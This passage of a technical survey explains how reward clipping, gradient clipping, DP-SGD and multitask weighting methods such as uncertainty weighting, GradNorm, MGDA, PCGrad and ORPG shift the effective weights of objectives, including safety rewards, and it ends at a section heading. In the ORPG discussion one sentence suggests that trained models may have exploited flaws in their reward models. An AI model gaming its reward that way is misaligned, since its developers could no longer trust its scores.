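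Some methods discard extreme values. In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model that judges which of two answers is better. Late in training, nearly all its judgments were correct. In a batch with 255 correct judgments and one error, the error's reward standardized to an advantage of about −16, which they considered a source of instability. Their filter sets every advantage beyond ±3 to zero, so the error receives no penalty.

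If the reward only marks answers right or wrong, this filter discards every error once the failure rate falls below 10%. In a batch of 256, 26 errors would each get an advantage of −2.97, but 25 would each get zero. The filter also discards successes on tasks that the model solves less than 10% of the time, which are the most useful ones for training. Zhang and colleagues report that their full method stayed stable where *REINFORCE++* collapsed after about 150 steps, but they also changed other parts of the training.

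A developer can also clip rewards on only one side. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (2024) caps high rewards for generated images at 1 and leaves low ones unlimited, which preserves severe penalties. *LongR* (2026) instead clips the low values of one of its rewards for answering questions about long documents. That reward can't exceed 1 but has no lower bound, and clipping it at −1 raised the overall benchmark score from 36.23 to 36.98. The extreme values came from a ratio that can become very large when its denominator is small, so they were a poor measure of how bad an answer was. The same cutoff would remove information from a penalty that measures real harm.

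Average scores are unlikely to show whether clipping has weakened the penalty for the worst answers. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried six clipping ranges on grade-school maths problems. Accuracy varied between 52% and 58% with no clear trend, and clipping at ±5 did as well as no clipping. Every wrong answer lowers accuracy by the same amount, so these results can't show whether the worst ones were penalised less.

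### Clipping the gradient of a whole batch

Developers also clip the gradient itself, to prevent one unusual batch from changing the model too much. If the gradient norm exceeds a threshold C, they shorten the whole vector to length C:

g ← g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

Gradient norm clipping scales down the whole gradient when its norm exceeds a threshold. *VinePPO* (2024), for example, uses a threshold of 1 in its reinforcement learning of language models. Clipping doesn't change the gradient's direction, so if a batch contains examples for several objectives, it multiplies all their contributions by the same factor and preserves the ratio between them.

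The ratio changes when each batch contains only one task, because each task then gets its own factor. Suppose task A's gradient has a norm of 20 and task B's a norm of 0.5. (For the mixed batch, the table assumes that the two gradients are at right angles.)

| | Task A | Task B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before clipping | 20 | 0.5 | 40 to 1 |
| One mixed batch, clipped at 1 | 1 | 0.025 | 40 to 1 |
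| Separate batches, each clipped at 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 to 1 |

The threshold now helps set the tasks' relative influence. The ratio would be 10 to 1 at a threshold of 5, and the tasks would be equal at 0.5 or below. Declared weights also stop working as expected. Doubling A's weight raises its norm from 20 to 40, but clipping cuts it back to 1. Doubling B's weight still has its full effect, because B's norm rises only to the threshold.

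The 2-to-1 ratio may be closer to what the developer wanted if A's gradient was large only because of an arbitrary reward scale. The mixed batch also has a drawback, since a spike in A's gradient cuts B's contribution from 0.5 to 0.025 for that step. To keep the original ratio with single-task batches, the developer can add one gradient from each task and clip the sum.

### Clipping the gradient of every example

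Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the trained model. The standard method for training under this limit, DP-SGD, clips each training example's gradient separately to a threshold S, adds the clipped gradients together, and then adds random noise in proportion to S. Clipping removes most of the influence of examples whose gradients are far larger than S, without changing gradients smaller than S.

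Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that this reduces accuracy much more for some groups than for others. In one experiment, they trained a network to recognize handwritten digits and cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500, while keeping about 6,000 examples of every other digit. They compared the 8s with the 2s, which the network rarely confuses with 8s.

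| Training | Accuracy on 8s | Accuracy on 2s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| Clipping and noise (private) | 77% | 98% |

Accuracy on the 8s was 93% with either clipping or noise alone, so most of the damage came from combining them. In ordinary training, the average gradient for the 8s started with a norm of 12, compared with less than 3 for the other digits. These larger gradients partly made up for the small number of 8s and were large enough to stand out from the noise. Clipping gradients to a norm of 1 removed both advantages, and more training didn't close the gap.

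The same pattern appeared in more realistic tasks. Private training reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces in a gender classifier trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, and more for tweets in African-American English in a sentiment classifier, where they made up 1,000 of 61,000 examples. But smaller groups did not always lose more accuracy. A classifier of plants and animals still did well on reptiles, a relatively small class.

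### Why some groups lose more

Later research put more emphasis on gradient size. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found that complex classes, as well as rare ones, lose accuracy, and proposed adapting the clipping to each group. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) attributes the harm mainly to a change in the direction of the combined gradient. For example, if two examples have gradients at right angles, with norms of 20 and 0.5, the sum points about 1 degree away from the larger gradient before clipping and 27 degrees away after each gradient is clipped at 1.

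The remedy from that research, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, scales every example's gradient by the same factor, as in the mixed batch. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested it and standard DP-SGD on six datasets. Standard DP-SGD lowered overall accuracy on all six and significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four. Tuning settings such as the learning rate specifically for private training narrowed the gap on three datasets but eliminated the added disparity on only one. After tuning, DPSGD-Global-Adapt had a significantly smaller accuracy gap than standard DP-SGD on two datasets. Demelius and colleagues consider it a reasonable alternative because it rarely made results worse, but not a dependable fix.

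Some methods adjust the threshold automatically during training, which can increase the harm. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that estimates an average. About 60% of the data points lie near 0 and 40% near 1, so the right answer is 0.4. As the estimate approaches 0, the majority's gradients shrink, and the threshold shrinks with them. Soon every minority point's gradient is clipped to the same tiny size, however far the point is from the estimate. As in Ms. Pac-Man, the update then depends on the number of contributions instead of their size, so the majority outweighs the minority and the estimate ends at 0.

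Zhao and colleagues prevent this by setting a minimum for the adaptive threshold. On two image datasets, accuracy on the worst class was more than 10 percentage points higher than with an adaptive threshold that had no minimum, and 5 points higher than with a constant threshold. The minimum is one more setting to choose, although a fixed value of 0.1 came close to the best results in all their tests.

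A low threshold can also help disadvantaged groups, because it allows the developer to add less noise for the same level of privacy. *Privacy at a Price* (2024) found that with a smaller threshold, the accuracy gap appeared only at stricter levels of privacy. Zhao and colleagues reconcile such findings with their own by suggesting that a lower threshold helps when noise causes most of the error and hurts when clipping does. They think clipping caused most of the error in their experiments.

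*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) derives an upper limit on each group's error in a small image-recognition network. The part of this limit due to privacy noise is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data. It also grows when the features that identify the group are weak relative to the noise. Privacy noise can therefore also reduce accuracy on unusual examples within a well-represented class, and balancing the classes would not prevent this.

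### When clipping cancels a declared weight

A developer might respond by giving the disadvantaged group more weight. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026) point out in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* that clipping can undo this. Suppose an example's gradient has a norm of 1, the clipping threshold is 1, and the developer gives the example's group a weight of 10. Clipping then reduces the weighted gradient's norm from 10 back to 1. Applying the weight after clipping would preserve the weight, but one person's data could then change the model ten times as much, and the developer would have to add more noise to keep the same privacy guarantee.

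Cairney-Leeming and colleagues instead set the weight through sampling. Their method samples more heavily from groups on which the model does badly, and lowers the clipping threshold for those groups to keep the privacy guarantee the same. They report substantially higher accuracy for the worst-off group than earlier methods achieved, with no loss in average accuracy. However, under a fixed privacy guarantee and over a long training run, the most that a group can contribute to each step is roughly proportional to its size, so the guarantee can rule out the weight that the developer wants for a very small group.

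## Balancing losses in multitask learning

A multitask network makes several kinds of prediction from the same input, and the tasks share most of its parameters. A network for self-driving cars might label every pixel of a street image as road, car or person (segmentation) and estimate each pixel's distance. Training usually minimizes a weighted sum of the tasks' losses.

The depth loss might be the average squared error in square metres. The usual segmentation loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. A plain sum of the two treats one square metre of depth loss as equal to one unit of cross-entropy, so the balance between the tasks depends on the unit chosen for depth. Suppose the depth loss is 0.25 and the segmentation loss is 0.5. If the developer records depth in millimetres instead of metres, the depth loss becomes 250,000 and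 its gradient also grows by a factor of a million. The data contain the same information, but segmentation now has almost no influence on training.

Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, pointed out this dependence on units and proposed a way to learn the weights. They tested it on small street images, where the tasks were segmentation, depth, and instance segmentation, which separates one car from the next.

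| Training | Segmentation overlap (higher is better) | Instance error (pixels) | Depth error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 59.4% | 4.61 | 0.640 |
| One network, equal weights | 50.1% | 3.79 | 0.592 |
| One network, learned weights | 63.4% | 3.50 | 0.522 |

Sharing a network with equal loss weights helped two tasks and badly hurt the third. When the weights were learned instead, all three tasks did better than in separate networks, which is an improvement regardless of how important each task is relative to the others.

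### Uncertainty weighting as a sum of logarithms

The method, called uncertainty weighting, estimates how noisy each task is. It assumes that the true value equals the network's prediction plus random error with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of σ. Fitting the data as well as possible then means minimizing

L/(2σ²) + log σ

where L is the average squared error. With the first term alone, training could make every error cost nothing by raising σ without limit, and the second term prevents this. Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives the best value:

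−L/σ³ + 1/σ = 0, so σ² = L

Substituting this back leaves ½ + ½ log L for each task, and the total becomes

½ (log L₁ + log L₂ + …) + constant

The gradient of ½ log L is ∇L/(2L), so each task's weight is 1/(2L). Losses of 4 and 0.04 receive weights of 0.125 and 12.5, a ratio of 1 to 100. Cutting either loss by 10% lowers the total by 0.053, although that is a reduction of 0.4 in the first loss and only 0.004 in the second.

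*TRACE* (2026) uses uncertainty weighting to train a network on heart recordings, where one loss is between 0.02 and 0.05 and another is between 4 and 8. At the best values of σ, the smaller loss would get 80 to 400 times the weight of the larger one. *Multi Task Denoiser Training for Solving Linear Inverse Problems* (2025) describes a version of this rule with fixed weights, which divides each loss by its value in an earlier training run.

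Units don't matter under this rule, because switching from metres to millimetres only adds a constant to log L. The rule also erases any priority a developer sets by multiplying a loss, as separate normalization of rewards does. Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, show that such weights cancel when the method divides each loss by its own current value. To have an effect, the weight must multiply the whole expression, including log σ. A weight of 3 then makes a 1% cut in that loss count about as much as a 3% cut in another.

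The network learns σ gradually, along with its other parameters. Kendall and colleagues report that σ settles within a few hundred steps. Kirchdorfer and colleagues found that the weights took much longer to recover from a poor starting value on NYUv2, a set of indoor images, needing about 100 of 400 passes through the data. In the final street-scene model of Kendall and colleagues, the learned weights for segmentation, depth and instance segmentation had a ratio of 43 to 1 to 0.16, so a unit of segmentation loss counted about 270 times as much as a unit of instance loss.

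### GradNorm step by step

Two losses of the same size can still have gradients of very different lengths. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, therefore adjust the weights according to the gradients themselves. Each training step includes the following calculation:

1. Measure the length of each task's weighted gradient, usually on the last layer that the tasks share, and take the average length across tasks.
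2. Divide each task's current loss by its loss at the start of training, then divide this ratio by its average across tasks. The result, r, is above 1 for tasks that are learning slowly and below 1 for those learning quickly.
3. Set a target length for each task's gradient, equal to the average length times r^α.
4. Move the weights a little so that the gradients come closer to their targets, and rescale the weights so that they add up to the number of tasks.

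The exponent α controls how much longer the target gradient is for a slow task than for a fast one. Suppose one task's loss has fallen to 20% of its starting value and another's to 60%. The average is 40%, so r is 0.5 for the first task and 1.5 for the second. When α is 0, both gradients have the same target length. The slow task's target is three times as long as the fast one's when α is 1, and 5.2 times as long when α is 1.5, the value that worked best on indoor images.

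To demonstrate GradNorm, Chen and colleagues trained a network on two similar tasks whose outputs differed in scale by a factor of 100. With equal weights, the task with larger outputs kept the network from learning the other, and GradNorm corrected this. Treating the tasks equally was clearly right because they were statistically identical apart from their scale. Equal treatment isn't guaranteed to be right for real tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that no single number measures multitask performance in every situation.

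They also trained networks on 90,000 indoor images to predict depth, room layout and surface normals (the direction each surface faces). GradNorm reduced the weight on depth to below 0.10, out of a total of 3 for the three tasks. The depth error on test images was still lower than with equal weights (0.629 metres, compared with 0.658), apparently because the network overfitted less. A larger weight gives a task more influence on the update, but doesn't always improve the result on that task.

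Multiplying a loss doesn't set priorities here either, because GradNorm lowers that task's weight to compensate.

### Weighting by the rate of decrease

Dynamic Weight Average (DWA), introduced by Liu, Johns and Davison (2018), in *End-to-End Multi-Task Learning with Attention*, needs only the losses, which makes it simpler than GradNorm. For each task, it divides the average loss in the latest pass through the data by the average loss in the pass before. A higher ratio ρ means slower progress and earns more weight:

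weight of task k = K · exp(ρₖ/T) / (exp(ρ₁/T) + exp(ρ₂/T) + …)

Here K is the number of tasks, and increasing T makes the weights more even. The researchers used T = 2. If one of two losses fell by 20% and the other didn't change, the ratios are 0.8 and 1, and the weights are 0.95 and 1.05.

This correction is small because, while no loss is rising, every ratio lies between 0 and 1, so no task can get more than 1.65 times the weight of another. DWA also doesn't correct for differences in units. Losses of 4 and 0.04 that fall at the same percentage rate get equal weights, so the first still has a hundred times the influence if its gradient is a hundred times as large. However, DWA does preserve the effect of declared weights.

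*FAMO* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) makes stronger use of rates by looking for the update that gives the largest possible percentage decrease in whichever loss is improving least. As long as every task keeps some weight in the solution, all the losses fall by the same percentage. The paper also shows that the updates stop at any minimum of the sum of log losses, which connects *FAMO* to the trade-off in uncertainty weighting.

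### Noisy, nearly solved and unsolvable tasks

The methods differ in which tasks they give more influence. The table shows whether each method increases or decreases the influence of a task that is going badly, or of one close to completion, relative to tasks that are still improving normally.

| Method | What it tries to equalize | Noisy task | Nearly solved task | Unsolvable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
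| Uncertainty weighting | The value of a 1% cut in each loss | Loses | Gains | Loses |
| GradNorm, α above 0 | Progress since the start of training | Gains | Loses | Gains |
| DWA | Progress in the latest pass | Gains slightly | Gains slightly once progress stops | Gains slightly |

Uncertainty weighting is meant to give noisy tasks less weight, which makes statistical sense because noisy labels carry less information. But σ² equals the whole remaining loss, whether it comes from noisy labels or from something the network hasn't learned yet, so a task can lose weight just because it is hard. A task's reliability also doesn't indicate how much the task matters, which is a problem for ENCORE's entropy weights for safety rules too.

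A nearly solved task has the opposite problem, because its weight rises as its loss falls. Kirchdorfer and colleagues saw this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photos with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Uncertainty weighting put much of the weight on a few attributes, such as baldness. The training loss on baldness became very small while the loss on new images rose. The average error across all attributes was 9.26% with uncertainty weighting, compared with 9.00% for equal weights and 9.24% for separate networks.

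GradNorm tends to keep raising the weights of tasks that cannot improve. In an experiment on face images by Chen and colleagues, the classifiers for glasses and head pose quickly settled on always predicting the most common answer and never improved. The researchers suggest detecting such tasks and leaving them out of the calculation. A task with noisy labels can also look slow to train, since its loss stops falling once only noise is left. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) notes that GradNorm, unlike uncertainty weighting, does not account for a task's uncertainty.

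In the same experiment, the network had to locate points on the face, such as the eyes and nose, as well as classify attributes such as gender. Uncertainty weighting raised the weight of locating the points relative to the classification tasks, while GradNorm often cut it to 0.01 or less. On the larger images, the error rate for classifying gender was 38.1% with uncertainty weighting, 18.6% with equal weights and 14.4% with GradNorm. The network also located the points slightly more accurately with GradNorm.

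Dynamic Weight Average (DWA) can't distinguish a finished task from a noisy or impossible one, because in all three cases the loss stops falling and the ratio of successive losses is close to 1.

### How often training samples each task

A task's influence also depends on how often it appears in training. If each step uses a single task, and task i comes up with probability pᵢ, the average update is proportional to

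p₁w₁g₁ + p₂w₂g₂ + …

Sampling a task twice as often has the same average effect as doubling its weight. Suppose a developer gives safety a weight of 3 and general chat a weight of 1, but only 10% of the training steps use safety examples and the rest use chat. Multiplying each weight by its task's share of the steps gives 0.3 for safety and 0.9 for chat, so chat counts three times as much as safety, the reverse of the ratio the developer set. When developers merge datasets of different sizes and sample every example equally often, the dataset sizes act as weights.

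Changing a task's sampling rate and changing its loss weight are equivalent only on average. Sampling a task 10% of the time with a weight of 5 gives it the same average influence as sampling it 50% of the time with a weight of 1, but its updates are rarer and larger. Gradient clipping may shrink those updates, but it doesn't reduce how often a task is sampled.

Sampling rates can also affect the relative importance of tasks even with loss balancing. When each training step uses one task, uncertainty weighting still sets σ² to that task's loss L, however often the task is sampled. A task sampled with probability p therefore has an effective weight of p/(2L). If one dataset supplies nine times as many steps as another, a 1% cut in its loss lowers the expected training objective nine times as much as a 1% cut in the other's.

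### Why the usual score is also a weighting

Researchers who compare these methods need one number to summarize several tasks. They usually take the average percentage change against single-task models, a score that *TabPFN-MT* (2026) still uses and credits to work from 2019:

score = average over all measures of ± (M − B)/B

M is the multitask network's result on a measure, B is the result of a network trained on that task alone, and the sign makes improvements positive. The score is a weighted sum with each measure's weight proportional to 1/B, so a 1% change in segmentation overlap counts as much as a 1% change in depth error.

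The score depends on whether researchers report a result as error or accuracy. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.5% is a 50% improvement, but the same change reported as accuracy, from 99% to 99.5%, is an improvement of only about 0.5%.

Kirchdorfer and colleagues used this score to compare weighting methods on Cityscapes, a set of street images. Their own method, UW-SO, starts from the inverse of each loss, as uncertainty weighting does. It then turns these numbers into weights that add up to 1, with an adjustable setting for how even the weights are. These are the results for SegNet, the smallest network they tested on these images:

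| Training | Segmentation overlap | Pixels labeled correctly | Absolute depth error | Relative depth error | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.723 | 0.927 | 0.0124 | 24.5 | – |
| Equal weights | 0.731 | 0.928 | 0.0157 | 76.7 | 59.9% worse |
| Uncertainty weighting | 0.718 | 0.923 | 0.0128 | 32.1 | 9.0% worse |
| UW-SO | 0.674 | 0.907 | 0.0130 | 25.2 | 4.4% worse |

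UW-SO does worse than uncertainty weighting on three of the four measures. It still has a better score because its relative depth error is lower, and that measure changes by much larger percentages than the others. The researchers used the same score on validation images to choose the settings for every method, so the tuning also favored settings that keep relative depth error low. A developer who cared mainly about segmentation would choose equal weights, which had the worst score of these three methods.

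Kirchdorfer and colleagues acknowledge that the score favors tasks with more measures and tasks that are easy to improve in percentage terms. On NYUv2, surface normals account for five of the nine measures. With equal weights, SegNet did better than separate networks on segmentation and depth but worse on normals, and its score was 4.6% worse. Averaging the measures within each task before averaging across the three tasks would change that score to an improvement of about 2.5%.

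Two alternatives to this score amount to different choices of weights. *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024) lists a version that accounts for the number of measures per task. *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025) also reports each method's average rank, which ignores how large the differences between methods are.

A small change in the logarithm of a number is approximately its percentage change. Uncertainty weighting and FAMO therefore treat equal percentage changes in losses as equally valuable, just as the score does with test results. A method built on this assumption can score well without producing the network a developer wants. Kendall and colleagues had already found that the best weights differed from task to task, and they ended by asking whether multitask learning is a well-posed problem without a higher-level goal.

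### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the methods from 2017 and 2018. *Accelerating Floating-Point Satisfiability Solving via Gradient Normalization* (2026) uses GradNorm in a system that searches for numbers satisfying a set of constraints. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Multi-Task Bioacoustic Classification* (2026) applies uncertainty weighting, DWA and GradNorm to a network that identifies both the species and the call type in bird recordings.

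Guo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning*, compared the older methods and many newer ones on two image datasets, NYUD-v2 (four tasks) and PASCAL-Context (five tasks). The table gives the average percentage change relative to single-task networks, where higher is better.

| Weighting | NYUD-v2, smaller network | NYUD-v2, larger network | PASCAL-Context, smaller network |
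|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −2.93 | −0.22 | −4.04 |
| Uncertainty weighting | −3.37 | −0.76 | −4.15 |
| GradNorm | −1.95 | +0.58 | −3.38 |
| DWA | −2.46 | +0.32 | −3.80 |
| FAMO | −3.62 | −0.57 | −4.17 |

GradNorm beat equal weights in all three settings. DWA did too, but by less, as expected from its small corrections. Uncertainty weighting and FAMO were slightly worse than equal weights each time. Some of these rankings depend on how the score weights the tasks. On PASCAL-Context, uncertainty weighting was better than equal weights at detecting edges but worse at predicting surface normals, so doubling the weight of edge detection in the score would put it ahead.

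Equal weights failed most clearly on edge detection. On NYUD-v2, the smaller network scored 67.1 on edges with equal weights and 72.4 when trained on edges alone. Guo and colleagues then tried a simple rule that divides each task's loss by the length of its gradient and multiplies it by the length of the combined gradient. The resulting weights averaged 114 for edge detection and 1.2 for segmentation. The edge score rose to 72.7, and the average change improved to +0.37, about as good as the result of a compute-intensive search for fixed weights. GradNorm, which has a similar purpose, scored only 68.2 on edges, perhaps because it starts from equal weights and changes them gradually.

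The same researchers tested whether noisy labels worsen the imbalance between tasks, using a separate three-task dataset. Noise lowered the results of multitask and single-task networks by similar amounts, about 16 and 17 percentage points. But they added noise to all three tasks at once, so the test doesn't show what happens when only one task is noisy.

The choice of method may matter less in larger networks. When Kirchdorfer and colleagues tested weighting methods on NYUv2, the best and worst were 13 percentage points apart with SegNet but only 3.4 and 3.1 points apart with two larger networks. They also found that many contradictory rankings in earlier papers came from using one learning rate for every method. Changing the weights often changes the size of the whole update, so a method can look better or worse depending on how well the shared learning rate suits it.

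## Rescaling and combining gradients

GradNorm adjusts the lengths of the tasks' gradients gradually. A more direct method computes each objective's gradient separately, divides it by its norm and adds the results. Every objective then contributes a vector of length 1, whatever the units of its reward or loss.

The scale factor of each objective is now one over its gradient norm, so it changes during training. A gradient shrinks as its objective nears its best value, but dividing by the norm cancels this effect. Suppose the norm of the safety gradient falls from 5 to 0.05 because almost every answer is already safe. With a declared weight of 1, the effective weight of safety rises from 0.2 to 20, and the safety gradient still moves the parameters as far as it did at the start. Steps of constant length overshoot when the optimum is close. The measured gradient is also mostly noise by then.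 If the true gradient has a length of 0.05 and the random choice of examples adds an error of length 0.5, the measured gradient can point in almost any direction, but it is still rescaled to the same length.

Scaling gradients to unit length also changes the effect of the weights. For example, a model might have a single parameter x and two losses, x² and (x − 1)², with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The ordinary weighted sum settles at x = 0.4. With unit gradients, the first loss pushes x towards 0 with a constant strength of 0.6, and the second pushes it towards 1 with a strength of 0.4. The first push is stronger everywhere between 0 and 1, so x goes all the way to 0. Even a slightly larger weight therefore gives one loss absolute priority. With equal weights, the pushes cancel between 0 and 1, so the result depends on the starting point. x stops as soon as it enters that range, near 1 if it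 came from the right and near 0 if it came from the left. The same thing happens in large models with two objectives, because their gradients point in opposite directions on the Pareto front (away from its ends).

### MGDA and the smaller gradient

Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, observe that nobody can rank two compromises between tasks without knowing the tasks' relative importance, which developers typically don't know. They adapted the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) to deep networks. MGDA finds the shortest weighted average of the tasks' gradients. If its length is zero, training stops because no small step improves every task. Otherwise, a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers every loss.

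Take two perpendicular gradients with norms of 10 and 1, and give them weights of α and 1 − α. The squared length of their average is

100α² + (1 − α)²

which is smallest when 200α = 2(1 − α), so α = 1/101. The weights are 1/101 for the stronger gradient and 100/101 for the weaker one. Multiplied by the norms, they give contributions of about 0.10 and 0.99, so the weaker gradient supplies ten times as much of the update. To first order, each loss falls by its gradient norm times the movement along that gradient. That is 10 × 10/101 for one loss and 1 × 100/101 for the other, or 0.99 for both.

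MGDA makes the two losses fall by equal amounts, each measured in its own units, so multiplying a loss to give it more importance has the opposite effect. If the developer multiplies the first loss by 10, its gradient norm rises to 100, its weight drops to 1/10,001 and its contribution shrinks to 0.01. The two losses still fall by equal amounts, but one unit of the multiplied loss is a tenth of a unit of the original, so the original loss now falls about a tenth as fast as before.

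When one objective is almost satisfied, MGDA slows progress on the others too, because its update is the shortest weighted average of the gradients, which can't be longer than the shortest gradient. If one gradient's length shrinks to 0.01, the update's length is at most 0.01, even if another loss could still fall much further.

Published results for MGDA may not show this preference for small gradients. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) note in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that the original code first rescales each gradient using its norm and the task's current loss. If both gradients in the example had unit length, MGDA would give each a weight of ½.

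### Nash-MTL and equal contributions

*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) introduces Nash-MTL, which treats each task as a player whose payoff is the first-order improvement in its loss. Among updates up to a fixed length, the method chooses the one that maximizes the product of the payoffs, which is the Nash bargaining solution from game theory. When the gradients are perpendicular, each task's weight is one over its gradient norm. In the example, the gradient norms are 10 and 1, so the weights are 0.1 and 1. Both gradients then contribute a length of 1 to the update, and the losses fall by 10 and 1.

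The solution follows from four axioms. One requires that multiplying a player's payoff by a constant leave the agreement unchanged, which amounts to treating all gradients as if they had the same length. Navon and colleagues call this the only one of the four that is not a natural assumption for multitask learning, but they keep it because a single large gradient could otherwise dominate. The axiom also means that multiplying a loss by a chosen weight has no effect.

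With two tasks, Nash-MTL's bargaining solution always points in the same direction as the sum of the unit gradients. With more tasks, it partly corrects for double counting when tasks have similar gradients. Suppose two tasks have gradients that point in nearly the same direction (a cosine of 0.9) and a third task's gradient is perpendicular to both. Adding unit gradients makes the similar pair's joint contribution 1.95 times as long as the third task's, while Nash-MTL reduces this ratio to 1.41.

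*Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) describes a version with unequal bargaining power for developers who have priorities. It multiplies the logarithm of each objective's payoff by a preference. When the gradients are perpendicular, each one's contribution is proportional to the square root of its preference, so preferences of 4 to 1 produce contributions of 2 to 1.

On QM9, a quantum chemistry dataset, networks trained on the plain sum of the losses did 177.6% worse on average than single-task networks. The figure was 120.5% for MGDA and 62.0% for Nash-MTL. A simpler baseline that is also unaffected by the scale of the losses reached 77.8%, so it achieved about 86% of Nash-MTL's improvement over the plain sum without any bargaining.

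### PCGrad and conflicting gradients

Two gradients conflict when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, so that a step along one makes the other objective worse. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced PCGrad, which changes only conflicting pairs. It removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

g₁ ← g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

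and likewise for g₂, then adds the results. Perpendicular gradients don't conflict, so in the running example PCGrad gives the plain sum.

The table shows first-order improvements for gradients with norms of 10 and 1, at right angles and then 120 degrees apart. Only the ratios within a row are comparable between rules, since the learning rate can offset differences in overall size.

| Rule | 90°: stronger | 90°: weaker | 120°: stronger | 120°: weaker |
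|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 100 | 1 | 95 | −4 |
| PCGrad | 100 | 1 | 75 | 0.75 |
| Unit gradients | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Nash-MTL | 10 | 1 | 7.1 | 0.71 |
| MGDA | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

PCGrad stops the weaker objective from getting worse, but it leaves the ratio of the improvements at 100 to 1. It therefore does little to help a developer worried that one reward's scale is too large.

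Yu and colleagues attribute the harm to conflict combined with very unequal gradient norms and a sharply curved loss, not to conflict alone. Under those conditions, a long step helps one task less and harms the other more than the gradients indicate. For two convex losses, they prove that PCGrad ends either at the optimum of the summed loss or at a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. In the one-parameter model, that point can be anywhere between 0 and 1. They expect the noise in real training to make exact opposition rare. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) criticizes PCGrad for having no clear objective at each step. It adds that PCGrad depends on handling the tasks in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

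Conflicting gradient directions may also be a smaller problem than differences in gradient scale. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues, 2023) compared the gradients of different tasks on the same image with the gradients of one task on different images. It found no consistent sign that directions conflict more between tasks than between images, but gradient norms differed more between tasks in every setting tested.

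### ORPG between raw and equal norms

If gradients rarely conflict, a method has to do something about compatible ones to make a difference. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, published such a method for language models in September 2026. It computes a separate policy gradient for each reward. When two gradients are compatible, it builds a reference direction

n₁^q u₁ + n₂^q u₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the gradient norms and u₁ and u₂ the gradients scaled to unit length. An exponent q of 1 gives the plain sum, and 0 gives equal contributions. The default of ½ turns a ratio of 10 to 1 into √10 to 1, or about 3.2 to 1.

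The update is a weighted average of this reference and the plain sum, rescaled to the length of the plain sum. The weight on the reference is 0.25 times the cosine of the angle between the gradients. For gradients with norms of 10 and 1 and a cosine of 0.6, the ratio of their contributions falls from 10 to about 7.8. When the gradients are perpendicular, the update is just the plain sum.

ORPG handles conflicting gradients in one of two ways. If the objectives have equal standing, it applies PCGrad. If the developer names a primary objective, it leaves that objective's gradient intact and removes only the part of the secondary gradient that opposes it. In the 120-degree example, suppose safety has the weaker gradient and helpfulness the stronger one. Making safety primary improves safety by 1 and helpfulness by 70. Making helpfulness primary improves helpfulness by 100 but worsens safety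 by 4.25, slightly more than the plain sum does.

Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, to be helpful and harmless. The scores are averages over three test sets, and higher is better.

| Training | Useful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.107 | 6.411 |
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 |
| Plain sum of separate gradients | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| ORPG | 5.589 | 6.904 |

ORPG beat GDPO by 0.415 on usefulness and 0.469 on harmlessness. More than half of the harmlessness gain also appeared with the plain sum, so that part came from elsewhere in the setup, such as how the researchers computed and clipped each reward's objective. The usefulness gain came almost entirely from the new rule. The same two reward models scored the answers in training and testing, and this experiment had no KL penalty, so some of the improvement may come from exploiting flaws in those models. The three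 ORPG runs also differed by about 0.001 or less on these averages, which is remarkably little for separately trained models.

In the mathematics experiment, the primary objective was correctness and the secondary objective was staying under 4,000 tokens. ORPG reached an average accuracy of 66.7%, compared with 65.5% before training, 60.7% with GRPO and 59.3% with GDPO. Its answers were longer than those of the other trained models but 19% shorter than the untrained model's. Simply adding the separate gradients gave 66.0%, so the rule for combining gradients explains little of the lead over GRPO and GDPO. A likelier reason is that ORPG and its variants compared lengths only among correct answers, so a short wrong answer received no reward for being short.

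### How RACO keeps the declared weights

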